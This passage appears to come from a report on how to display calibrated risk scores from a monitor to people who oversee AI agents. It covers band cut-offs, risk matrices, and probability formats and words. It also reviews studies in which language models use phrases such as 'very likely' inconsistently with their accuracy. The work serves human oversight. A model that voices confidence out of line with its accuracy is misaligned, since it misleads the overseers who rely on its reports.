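|---|---|---|---|
| All four scores | 0.0103 | 200 | 1,180 |
| Three bands, with 0.4% and 2.5% merged | 0.0099 | 1,000 | 1,340 |
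| Two bands, cut at 5% | 0.0079 | 20 | 1,900 |
| Two bands, cut at 0.5% | 0.0069 | 200 | 1,180 |
| No score | 0 | 0 | 3,980 |

A two-band display split at the action threshold discards a third of the information but leads to no greater losses than the full scores. Splitting at 5% instead keeps more information but adds 720 units a day in losses. The lower band's average risk is then 0.095%, so the overseer passes everything in it, including the 180 actions with a 2.5% risk.

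The three-band display shows more clearly that a display can keep most of the information and still lead to worse decisions. It keeps 96% of the bits, more than any other way of merging the four scores into three bands, but it merges the two scores on either side of the threshold. The combined band averages 0.79%, so the overseer stops every action in it, including 800 that should pass.

Mutual information and loss rank these mergers differently because mutual information increases with any improvement in prediction, whereas the loss changes only when a decision changes. Merging the actions at 2.5% with those at 52.5% removes six times as many bits as merging 0.4% with 2.5%, but it adds no loss, because the overseer stops both groups anyway. A designer who knows which decisions the score will inform should therefore compare displays by their loss, though retained information is a reasonable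 guide when those decisions are unknown.

### When finer levels are worth having

Two bands work as well as the full scores only because the example fixes the costs, gives the overseer unlimited time and assumes they know only the score. If any of these assumptions is relaxed, the finer scores become useful again.

Two bands that suit one cost of a missed harm can fail when that cost changes. Suppose the company gives its agents access to customer data, and the cost rises from 199 to 999. The threshold drops to 0.1%, so an overseer with the full scores would now also stop the 800 actions at 0.4%, and would lose 2,780 units a day. An overseer with the two bands can't pick out those 800 actions. They sit in the lower band, which averages 0.05%, so the overseer passes the whole band and loses 5,180. The bands also fail if the cost drops to 9, which raises the threshold to 10%. The upper band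 averages 7.5%, so the overseer passes everything and loses 180 units a day. Stopping the 20 worst actions would have limited the loss to 95. For most agents, severity varies from one action to the next, so one pair of probability bands can't suit every action.

Review time matters even if the costs stay the same. If an overseer has time to inspect 50 actions and picks them at random from the 200 in the upper band, they will find an average of 3.75 harmful ones. If they can see the scores, they can inspect all 20 actions at 52.5% and 30 of those at 2.5%, and will find an average of 11.25.

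Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, prove that this advantage is general. One calibrated score refines another if it splits the other's levels into finer ones that average to the original levels. For any share of cases selected, using the refined score catches at least as many true cases, raises no more false alarms, and makes at least as large a share of the selections correct. The paper's main concern is fairness between groups. Suppose a lender knows exactly who will repay in one group and gives everyone in another group a calibrated 50%. If the lender requires a 70% chance of repayment, it approves every good borrower in the first group and nobody in the second, although half of them would have repaid. A monitor that gives all of an unfamiliar agent's actions the same risk score could treat that agent's users similarly.

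Finer levels also help overseers who have evidence of their own. Suppose an overseer notices that a command contacts an unknown server, and that at every level of the score this is five times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. The observation multiplies the odds of harm by five. It raises an action at 0.4% to 2.0%, enough to justify stopping it, but raises an action at 0.02% only to 0.1%, which is low enough to allow. If the display shows only "low" for both, the overseer starts from the band's average of 0.05%, arrives at 0.25%, and allows both actions.

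*Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) uses the example of a referee who knows that some players foul more than others but can remember only a few categories of player. The referee judges each incident by combining an imperfect view of it with the typical foul rate for the player's category. Treating each player as typical of their category leads to some extra wrong calls. When there are many categories, the extra loss falls roughly as 1/K², where K is the number of categories. At that rate, going from 4 categories to 8 would remove about three quarters of the extra loss. An overseer who reads each command before deciding is like the referee and will gain from more risk levels, but one who has to stop or pass actions on the score alone may need only two.

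### How many levels people can identify

More levels are useful only if the overseer can tell which one they are looking at. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people had to name the level of a single stimulus they saw or heard. In one, listeners assigned numbers to tones of different pitch and heard the right answer after each attempt. They never confused two or three tones, seldom confused four, and often made mistakes with five or more. As the number of tones increased, the mutual information between the tones and the answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, which is equivalent to identifying about six tones perfectly.

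Across all the properties Miller considered, the limit averaged 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels, and ranged from 3 to 15 levels. The limits for some common visual channels are as follows.

| Property | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Position along a line | 3.2 to 3.9 | 9 to 15 |
| Angle of a line | 2.8 to 3.3 | 7 to 10 |
| Hue | 3.1 | 9 |
| Length of a line | 2.6 to 3.0 | 6 to 8 |
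| Area | 2.6 to 2.7 | 6 |
| Brightness | 2.3 | 5 |

These numbers are far below the number of levels people can distinguish side by side. The bar in the previous section has about 100 distinguishable lengths, but a person who sees one bar alone can reliably name only six to eight. Naming a length requires a stable memory of the whole scale, which isn't needed to see that two bars differ.

Making the levels more distinct doesn't remove the limit. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) describes an experiment in which spreading a set of tones over a much wider range of pitch had almost no effect on how well people identified them. Two neighbouring stimuli that people identify almost perfectly as a pair become much harder to identify within a larger set. People also judge each stimulus to be closer to the previous one than it really is. The paper proposes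 that they judge each stimulus by its difference from the last, without consulting a stored scale. If risk displays work the same way, an overseer who has just seen a long bar will tend to overestimate a shorter one that follows.

Practice can increase the number of levels people can identify. Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2009), in *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification*, had 12 people learn to name 30 line lengths over ten sessions. The information in their answers rose by about 0.8 bits, equivalent to identifying 1.7 times as many levels, and they were still improving at the end. They received feedback after each of several thousand trials. No overseer will get that much feedback on rare harms, but an overseer could practise identifying the scale's levels in the same way.

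Redundant cues also help people distinguish more levels. In an experiment Miller cites, people transmitted 4.1 bits when size, brightness and hue all changed together, against an average of 2.7 bits when only one of them changed. A display that gives each band its own position, colour and symbol can therefore support more bands than one that uses colour alone.

Miller's limit of seven levels applies to unlabelled colours, tones and bars, which an overseer has to identify from memory. It doesn't apply to printed probabilities, because an overseer can simply read "2.5%". Tick marks on an axis also remove much of the need to identify levels from memory. Even for unlabelled displays, seven is a maximum, and a designer has no reason to use all seven levels if the overseer has only two or three possible responses.

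### Risk matrices

A risk matrix divides likelihood (or frequency) and severity into levels, and the colour of each cell shows its priority. An overseer of AI agents needs to know both likelihood and severity, so a matrix is a tempting display.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, shows that the colours in a risk matrix can mislead even when the inputs are right. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, possibly less than 10%. One reason is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. For example, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, put twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit into a matrix and found that those rated "low" differed in risk, measured as frequency times severity, by a factor of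 1,000.

A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives Cox's example, which uses an American military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the top frequency rating, but the severity of the one-ounce spill is rated negligible. The matrix therefore rates the first leak medium and the second high, even though the first spills 52.5 pounds a week and the second spills 10.

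Cox's most serious criticism is that a risk matrix can rank hazards worse than random guessing does. This happens when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so worse events tend to be rarer. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity, and a two-by-two matrix divides each axis at 0.5. A hazard with a frequency and severity of 0.375 falls in the low cell, though its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.14, while one with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 falls in a medium cell with a risk of only 0.09. No medium hazard on this line is riskier than a low one, so a coin toss would rank such pairs better than the matrix does. Negative correlations are common because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst events.

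Careful colouring reduces these errors but can produce odd results. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains Cox's rules for a matrix whose axes run from 0 to 1. Every red risk must exceed every green one, no small step up may lead directly from green to red, and cells that cover similar risks must have similar colours. Only one three-colour design for a three-by-three matrix obeys all the rules. Its top right cell is red, its left column and bottom row are green, and its other cells are yellow. Any event in the lowest probability band is therefore green, however severe. If that band included everything below 1%, an agent's 0.4% chance of wiping out a company's records would be green.

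Defenders reply that matrices help direct attention. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, matrices quickly show the most significant issues and spare senior managers the detail on minor ones. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices can mislead, particularly when users are inexperienced or biased. But expertise can't prevent the fuel-leak error, because the categories themselves cause it.

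A better defence is that the worst errors may be uncommon in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues chose the transfusion infections because frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition Cox warned about. The matrix still put the real infections into categories in the right order. They produced a reversal only by adding hypothetical hazards that fell in a gap in their data. They conclude that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not let the matrices determine them. However, the test covered only twelve infections, and most fell into the same low category, which left few chances for a reversal.

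In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) try to repair the risk matrix for weather warnings. They consider a matrix with separate columns for moderate, severe and extreme weather, in which a 10% chance of moderate weather triggers a yellow warning. A forecast of 9% for each category triggers no warning, but a forecast of 11% for moderate weather and zero for the others triggers a yellow one. The first forecast is clearly worse, with a 27% chance of at least moderate weather. Taggart and Wilke therefore make the columns cumulative ("moderate or worse", "severe or worse"). The forecaster chooses a probability band for each column, and the highest resulting warning applies. With this change, raising the likelihood or severity can never lower the warning.

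Krisper would replace matrices entirely with quantities. That is usually better for an overseer of AI agents, because the monitor already produces a probability and software can compare it with a threshold that depends on severity. A matrix adds rounding errors to a calculation that the software can do exactly. Matrices are easier to justify where people have only rough judgements of likelihood and severity. Sutherland and colleagues found in experiments that clearer labels help people read a matrix, but labels can't correct a wrongly coloured cell.

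### Risk bands in criminal justice

Courts and prisons have used banded risk scores for decades. MnSTARR, a tool for prisoners in Minnesota, is typical. Greene and colleagues describe how its developer used records of 11,375 men released between 2003 and 2006 to predict whether a prisoner would be convicted again within four years. The tool sorts people into four risk levels, with different cut-offs for men and women and for different types of crime. A person's level helps determine how closely officers supervise them after release. Designers of such tools also consider how much the authorities can afford to spend on each level when choosing how many to use.

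The bands omit several things a judge might want to know, such as where a person falls within a band. If "medium" ran from 20% to 40%, somebody at 21% would have the same label as somebody at 39%, and a different one from somebody at 19%. The label also doesn't show the period the prediction covers. Greene and colleagues cite a study of violent reoffending in which the base rate was 15% over 3.5 years, 31% over six years and 43% over ten. A person who is unlikely to commit a violent crime within three years may be quite likely to do so within ten, and "medium risk" could describe either prediction. Two tools with different bands can also rate the same man differently, as they did in *State v. Gordon*.

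Supporters of risk tools argue that the tools make judges more consistent. If similar offenders get similar scores, judges have less room to sentence them differently and can say they applied the same model to every case. A probability would be just as consistent as a band, though, because the tool would give every judge the same number. Bands can also make judges' responses to that risk more consistent. Two judges may disagree about how much supervision a 22% risk deserves, but they will agree more often if the rules attach a level of supervision to each band.

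So the argument for bands works best where each band stands for an agreed action. But two nearly identical people on either side of a cut-off get different treatment, and if the cut-off is badly placed, using it consistently repeats the same mistake in every case. Showing the probability beside the band would let a judge see when someone is close to a cut-off. It would also give judges more room to disagree, and measuring how much consistency is lost would require comparing real decisions made with and without the number.

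Greene and colleagues propose a test that is useful for any banded score. Developers could reasonably choose different data, definitions and models, and a good tool should put a person in the same category under most of these choices. If an equally defensible choice often moves people from "medium" to "high", the evidence doesn't support such a precise boundary.

### Placing the cut-offs

The number of different responses available to the overseer should determine the number of bands. A designer can place the cut-offs between bands in six steps.

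1. **List the responses and their costs.** Suppose the company adds a third option to passing and stopping: an automatic second check that costs 0.2 units per action, catches 80% of harmful actions and never flags harmless ones. For an action with risk p, passing costs 199p on average. The check costs 0.2 + 39.8p, because a fifth of the harms still get through. Stopping costs 1 − p.

2. **Put a cut-off wherever the cheapest response changes.** The lines for passing and checking cross at p = 0.13%, and those for checking and stopping cross at 2.0%. This gives three bands. The overseer passes the actions at 0.02%, sends those at 0.4% to the check and stops the rest, for a loss of 831 units a day instead of 1,180. If some response is never the cheapest, it doesn't need a band.

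3. **Repeat the calculation with other plausible costs.** In the original example, a wide range of costs leads to the same 200 stops, so the designer doesn't need a precise figure. If the cut-offs move past many actions when the costs change, or if severity differs between actions, the software should calculate the threshold for each action and assign the band from that.

4. **Allow for the overseer's own evidence.** If overseers combine the band with what they read in the command, Varshney and Varshney's method applies. It starts with a guess at a typical risk for each band and puts each boundary where the expected costs of acting on the two neighbouring typical risks are equal. It then chooses the typical risk that minimises the loss within each band, and repeats both steps until the boundaries settle. The designer should try several starting points, because the procedure can settle on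 a solution that only beats its close neighbours. Where nobody can estimate the costs, the algorithm in *Quantization of Binary-Input Discrete Memoryless Channels* (2011) finds the bands that keep the most bits. For a score with 100 possible values, the work grows at worst in proportion to 100³, or a million, which is trivial for a computer. The designer should still check that no band merges cases that clearly need different responses.

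5. **Test the bands on past cases.** Each band needs enough inspected cases to show how often harm occurs in it. The designer should also count how many actions change bands when the developers retrain the monitor on slightly different data. If many do, the display should mark actions near a cut-off as borderline.

6. **Keep the score behind the band.** The software should record the exact probability, show it on request and use it to sort cases within each band, so that an overseer who runs out of time has dealt with the worst ones first. When costs or base rates change, the company can then move the cut-offs and recalculate the bands for old cases. If it had stored only the words "low" and "high", it could not do this.

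## Stating the risk in percentages, frequencies or words

A display could show the 2.5% risk in the running example as "2.5%", "25 in 1,000", "1 in 40", 25 coloured squares among 1,000, or a word such as "unlikely". The first four are mathematically the same, but people don't always react to them the same way.

The table gives the example's risks in several forms. The last two columns use official terms. The European Commission defines terms for how often medicines cause side effects, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines terms for how likely its findings are.

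| Risk | 1 in X | Per 1,000 | European Commission | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 | Rare | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 0.4% | 1 in 250 | 4 | Uncommon | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 0.5% (action threshold) | 1 in 200 | 5 | Uncommon | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 2.5% | 1 in 40 | 25 | Common | Very unlikely |
| 52.5% | 1 in 1.9 | 525 | Very common | About as likely as not |

An overseer who knew both vocabularies would find the same 2.5% described as "common" in one and "very unlikely" in the other.

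Most experiments on these formats come from health communication. The Making Numbers Meaningful project reviewed those published up to 2020 and rated the evidence on each question from strong to insufficient. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers how well people find, remember and calculate with a single probability. *Part 2*, by the same group (2025), covers how large a risk seems and what people do about it. The participants were patients and other members of the public, so the results may not apply fully to an overseer who reads hundreds of risks a day.

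### Percentages and counts

Percentages and counts such as "10 in 100" seem to make a risk feel equally large. Ancker and colleagues found five usable comparisons, none with a significant difference, and rated this evidence as strong. However, in a newer experiment, *From numerical to empathy* (2025), people judged small risks to be 13.8 points higher on average when stated as percentages rather than as counts out of 100, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 3.1 to 24.5).

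The evidence on understanding is equally mixed. In one experiment that Ancker and colleagues cite, people found figures in a table about a drug more easily when the table used percentages alone than when it used counts alone or both together. Another experiment slightly favoured counts, and a third favoured percentages. An older review of 91 studies, *Evidence based risk communication systematic review*, also found the comparison inconclusive.

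Extra digits do more harm than the choice between percentages and frequencies. People remembered whole-number percentages best, and their recall got worse with each added decimal place, up to three. More digits also made a risk seem larger. If a monitor outputs 2.4731%, the display should round it to 2.5%, or could avoid the decimal by showing "25 in 1,000".

Another practical advantage of counts is that the writer has to say what is being counted. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for people who design aids for patients, objects to statements like "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because they don't specify a group. "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" is fine, as is the same statement with "10 in 100 people". A percentage works as well as a count if the designer names the group.

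The display should also always give the chance of harm, not the chance of safety. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that a bad outcome seems more likely when people read its probability than when they read the probability of avoiding it. They also found that this framing strongly affects risky choices. If one action were labelled "2.5% risk" and the next "97.5% safe", an overseer might well treat two equal risks differently.

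### A base-rate problem in percentages and in counts

A natural frequency states a risk as a count out of a group, such as 3 in 1,000. Ancker and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a set of counts from the same group of cases. Natural frequencies in this narrower sense have a clear advantage over percentages because they make it easier to combine several figures.

Suppose an overseer knows that 0.2% of all proposed actions are harmful, and that the monitor in the running example flags 75% of the harmful actions and 1.85% of the harmless ones. The monitor has just flagged an action. How likely is that action to be harmful?

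With percentages, the overseer needs Bayes' theorem:

P(harmful, given a flag) = (0.002 × 0.75) / (0.002 × 0.75 + 0.998 × 0.0185) ≈ 7.5%.

The same problem can be stated in counts. Of 10,000 actions, 20 are harmful, and the monitor flags 15 of them. It also flags 185 of the 9,980 harmless actions, so 15 of the 200 flagged actions (7.5%) are harmful.

The second version is easier because the counts already include the base rate. The percentages refer to three different groups (all actions, the harmful ones and the harmless ones), so the overseer has to multiply to get back to a common group. An overseer who skips that step may wrongly answer 75%. Replacing each percentage with a separate count doesn't help, because "750 of every 1,000 harmful actions and 18.5 of every 1,000 harmless ones" still leaves out the base rate.

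In a 1995 experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, students solved 16% of Bayesian reasoning problems when the information was given as percentages and 46% when it was given as natural frequencies. In a 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, the averages were 4% and 24%.

*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (2025), a trial with 329 medical and psychology students, found that natural frequencies also did better than odds. When the problem used natural frequencies, 36.2% of students worked out the chance that a positive test was right, compared with 21.6% when it used odds and likelihood ratios (how many times more common a test result is among people with the disease than among those without it). The advantage was smaller among students who had never seen such a problem, and it was not statistically significant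 among the psychology students.

Even with the better format, most people in these studies got the answer wrong. An overseer shouldn't have to do this calculation, because the software can do it and display "15 of the 200 flagged actions are harmful".

### 1 in X and other changing denominators

Of the numerical formats, "1 in X" has the clearest effect on how large a risk seems. Ancker and colleagues counted 22 findings that compared it with other formats, and in 16 of them people thought the risk was larger, or worried more about it, when it was given as 1 in X. *From numerical to empathy* found the same for small risks. The effect may extend to decisions, since 1 in X, framing and adding anecdotes are the only techniques with moderate or strong evidence of changing people's health behaviour or intentions.

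An anecdote beside the risk score, such as a note that an agent deleted a customer's records last month, would probably make the risk seem higher to an overseer, even if the score already accounted for that incident.

The 1-in-X format is also awkward for comparing cases because a larger X means a smaller risk. An overseer has to remember that 1 in 250 is safer than 1 in 40. The format has no natural way to express probabilities such as 52.5%.

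A list of risks is hard to read if the denominator changes from row to row. Suppose one action's risk is given as "3 in 120" and the next as "8 in 2,000". The first risk is 2.5% and the second 0.4%, but an overseer who looks only at the first number in each pair will pick the wrong action as more dangerous. Psychologists call this denominator neglect. In a 1997 study by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when told that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told that it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second risk is nearly twice as high.

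Later studies have not consistently found that denominators change how large a risk seems. Four of the five findings that Ancker and colleagues compare showed no effect. There is better evidence that people calculate more accurately with rates when the denominators match, which is reason enough to keep them the same.

A display that shows the evidence behind its risk estimates can easily end up using different denominators. For example, the company may have inspected 120 past actions with one score and 2,000 with another. The display should convert both risks to the same base, such as 25 in 1,000 and 4 in 1,000, and put the number of inspected actions on a separate line. A base of 1,000 suits the running example because it turns the risks near the threshold into small whole numbers. The display can show the risk for the 9,000 safest actions, which is 0.2 in 1,000, as "fewer than 1 in 1,000".

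### Icon arrays

An icon array is a grid of symbols, one for each case, with harmful cases in a different colour. For a 2.5% risk, 25 of 1,000 squares might be orange and the rest grey. The array shows both parts of the fraction, which makes the denominator hard to ignore.

Full arrays tend to make a risk look smaller than numbers do. Five findings in Ancker and colleagues' review showed this, while five others showed no difference. Adding an array to a count such as "4 in 100" hardly changes how large the risk seems, but an array can reduce the exaggeration that the "1 in X" format produces.

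People judge a risk to be larger when a display leaves out the grey squares and shows only the affected cases. For example, four coloured figures in a row make a risk seem larger than the same four among 96 others. A designer might show only the harmful cases to save space, but this would bring back denominator neglect.

The shape and arrangement of the symbols matter less. People perceive the same risk whether the symbols are blocks or human figures, though they remember it better with human figures. Scattering the coloured symbols instead of grouping them makes little difference to the perceived risk, but grouped symbols are presumably easier to count.

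Icon arrays work poorly for rare harms because they need too many symbols. A risk of 0.02% would be two coloured symbols in 10,000, and in a square 200 pixels wide each symbol would be 2 pixels across. Arrays also take up too much space for a queue of 200 actions. They would be more useful in training, where a new overseer could see what 25 in 1,000 looks like, or on the page that opens for a single action.

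A logarithmic line takes up less room but may exaggerate the risk. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people perceive risks as larger, and worry more, when they see them on a logarithmic line than when they read them as 1 in X. The lines in those studies also showed other risks for comparison, so the scale may not be the cause. Even so, the finding is another reason to mark the action threshold on a logarithmic bar.

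### How widely people read the same word

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, thought this meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed fixed meanings, such as 93% for "almost certain" and 75% for "probable", each with a margin on either side.

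Kent's lowest term, "almost certainly not", stood for 7%, give or take about 5 points. An action with a 2.5% risk is just inside that range, but one with a 0.4% risk is below it. Kent designed the scale for questions such as whether a country would go to war, and for rare harms it has no word for a risk below the threshold.

Later studies found that this much variation is common. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have read "possible" as anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. That average combines answers from people who take "possible" to mean about as likely as not and people who take it to mean only that the event can't be ruled out.

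People also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its outcome is severe. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged "possible" deafness to be more likely than "possible" insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally prevalent. This is probably because people know that speakers soften bad news, and correct for it. An overseer might similarly read "possible data loss" as more probable than "possible formatting error", and so count the severity twice, once when estimating the probability and again when weighing how bad a missed harm would be.

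The number people assign to a probability word can depend on how researchers ask for it. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 54% of users and 53% of professional forecasters put "likely" at 50% or less when they answered with a frequency. Fewer than 20% of users did so when they answered with a percentage or rated their certainty. Any table that assigns numbers to probability words is therefore somewhat arbitrary.

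Official definitions don't solve the problem if the reader has to look them up or remember them. The European Commission's word "common" covers risks from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Twelve findings in Ancker and colleagues' review compared the Commission's words with the numbers they stand for, and overall the words made the risks seem larger. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), an earlier meta-analysis of ten trials, also found that readers of patient information overestimated the risk of side effects described in words. Other vocabularies can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate risks.

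### Putting the number beside the word

The most thorough work on this problem concerns the IPCC's terms, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por had people read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probability each one conveyed. Readers gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Giving readers the IPCC's table of definitions helped less than printing the numerical range right after the term in each sentence.

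Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages in 2014. People again read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and their readings were again closer to the official meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the word. On a risk display, putting the number next to the label is therefore a stronger remedy than a legend in the corner that defines "low" as under 0.5%.

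Adding a number to a verbal label makes the label's meaning precise, but the label may still affect how people feel about the number. In one experiment that Ancker and colleagues cite, adding a word to a 1-in-X figure made the risk seem larger. However, they found only three usable findings on combining words and numbers, and these were inconsistent. Evaluative words have a clearer effect. Calling a test result "positive" or "normal" amplified people's reaction to the probability beside it, upwards or downwards. An overseer may therefore react more strongly to "2.5%, suspicious" than to "2.5%" alone.

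### The case for words and the case for numbers

Words have some advantages. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people can seldom work out a precise probability for what they believe, and that using a vague word may then be more honest than giving an exact figure. Numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence supports, particularly when they come from a machine, and people who are uncomfortable with numbers may misread them. A word, like a band, can also indicate what a busy reader should do.

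The case for numbers is much stronger when a calibrated estimate exists. An overseer can compare 2.5% with a threshold of 0.5%, but can't do that with "unlikely". The company can count harmful actions and find that its 2.5% estimate should have been 4%, but the same count wouldn't show that "unlikely" was wrong. Two overseers can also see from numbers that they disagree, when they might have agreed on a word that each reads differently.

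Studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite found that people giving an estimate tend to prefer words and people receiving one tend to prefer numbers, although this varies with the subject. Designers are giving the estimate, so they should be wary of choosing words just because they feel natural to write.

Clinicians seem to share the listener's preference for numbers. *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS* (Ouaret Sorr and Ryland, 2026) reports interviews with 15 British doctors and nurses about a tool that estimates the risk of suicide after self-harm. Eleven preferred its percentages to categories such as "low risk", though clinicians also wanted clearer guidance on what level should worry them. The interviews show only what these clinicians liked, and Ancker and colleagues found only weak evidence on which formats patients prefer.

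### What language models mean by "likely"

Language models express uncertainty in the same words, which often reach overseers unedited. Whether that causes trouble depends on how a model interprets a word and whether it uses the word in the right cases.

Models interpret probability words in ways quite close to how people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number for each of 11 expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%.

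Models otherwise tended to assign somewhat higher probabilities to words than people do. The difference is small on a scale from 0 to 100, but it means that an overseer who reads that harm is "unlikely" will tend to assume a lower risk than the model would state as a number.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converts between numbers and words consistently. They gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then separately asked it to turn that word back into a number. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. Four models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. The test used numbers from the whole range, so errors near zero may be smaller. But an average error of 4.5 points is more than twice the gap between 0.4% and 2.5% that the overseer's decision depends on.

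How models use the words in practice is a bigger problem. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models answer questions with expressions of doubt and recorded which answers were right. They gave each expression a value between 0 and 1, and adjusted these values until their average in each answer predicted correctness as well as possible. They then compared the values for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on science questions with the average human reading of each expression.

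| Expression | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Human reading |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

In these answers, "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely". The exact values deserve little trust, because they come from one model and one set of questions, and Duan and colleagues note that values for rare expressions are unstable. The zero for "likely" may reflect only a few bad answers. But the problem also appeared on a collection of school mathematics problems, where human readings of GPT-4o's words were worse than chance at predicting which of its answers were correct.

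The two studies are compatible, because a model can correctly report what "very likely" means to people and still use the phrase where it doesn't apply.

Training can improve the match between a model's wording and its uncertainty. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models the same questions repeatedly and measured how consistent the answers were. They then scored how well the wording of each answer reflected that consistency, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. The models initially scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised this to between 0.55 and 0.59, and training them on suitably worded answers raised it to as much as 0.79. Because this method matches wording to consistency rather than accuracy, a model that repeats the same mistake every time would still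 sound certain.

### What users make of hedged answers

People tend to overestimate how accurate a model's answers are. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, when they showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People's judgements were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal confidence, meaning the probability a model gave to its chosen answer. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

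Both gaps narrowed when the researchers rewrote the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, using phrases such as "I am not sure" when it was low. The internal confidence held useful information about the model's errors that its usual wording did not convey.

Hedged wording can also help people resist wrong answers. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

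In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, people accepted far fewer wrong moves when the AI expressed doubt about moves the experimenters knew were wrong. The experiment also shows that badly placed doubt can worsen people's decisions. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, people accepted 50% of wrong moves, compared with 57% when the AI described its moves without hedging, but they also accepted only 60% of right moves, down from 79%. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% where the AI hedged on a right move. It rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, where the AI failed to hedge on a wrong one, perhaps because people who have seen some hedges take their absence as reassurance. With about 42 people in each group, most of these differences are uncertain.

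A plain description of the move reduced acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57%, even though the AI sounded just as confident as before. A line such as "deletes 4,100 rows from the live customer table" may therefore be more useful to an overseer of agents than a model's remarks about how sure it is.

### When "very likely" goes straight onto the display

Suppose the company in the running example drops its calibrated monitor and asks a language model to comment on each action. The model writes "very likely safe" beside every action with a risk of 0.02%, 0.4% or 2.5%. This fits the IPCC's definition of "very likely", since all three have at least a 90% chance of being safe. But the phrase describes 9,980 of the 10,000 actions, including actions on both sides of the 0.5% threshold.

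An overseer who takes the phrase as reassurance will stop only the other 20 actions and lose 1,900 units a day, the same as with two bands divided at 5%. An overseer who reads "very likely" as about 85%, the average human reading, will infer a 15% risk of harm. That is 30 times the threshold, so this overseer should stop everything, which loses 9,980 units a day. Both readings are reasonable, but neither lets the overseer identify the 180 actions with a 2.5% risk.

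This example generously assumes that the model uses "very likely" only when it is true. If the model uses the phrase as erratically as GPT-4o did on the science questions, the phrase could also appear beside the 20 worst actions.

The company can fix this by recalibrating the phrase like any other raw score. If 14 of 2,000 inspected actions that the model called "very likely safe" were harmful, the display should show "7 in 1,000" instead of the phrase. The count is valid only for that model and prompt, so the company has to repeat it whenever either changes. If actions given the same phrase carry very different risks, the company also needs a finer score.

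### A template for the 2.5% case

For an action at 2.5%, the sentence on the display should name the group and the harmful event, and give the threshold with the same denominator. It can leave out words like "unlikely", because the comparison with the threshold already tells the overseer what to do. The percentage can stay beside the mark on the scale, while the sentence uses counts:

> About 25 of every 1,000 commands with a score like this one destroy or leak data the user did not ask the agent to touch. The limit for letting a command run is 5 in 1,000.

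## Showing how uncertain the estimate itself is

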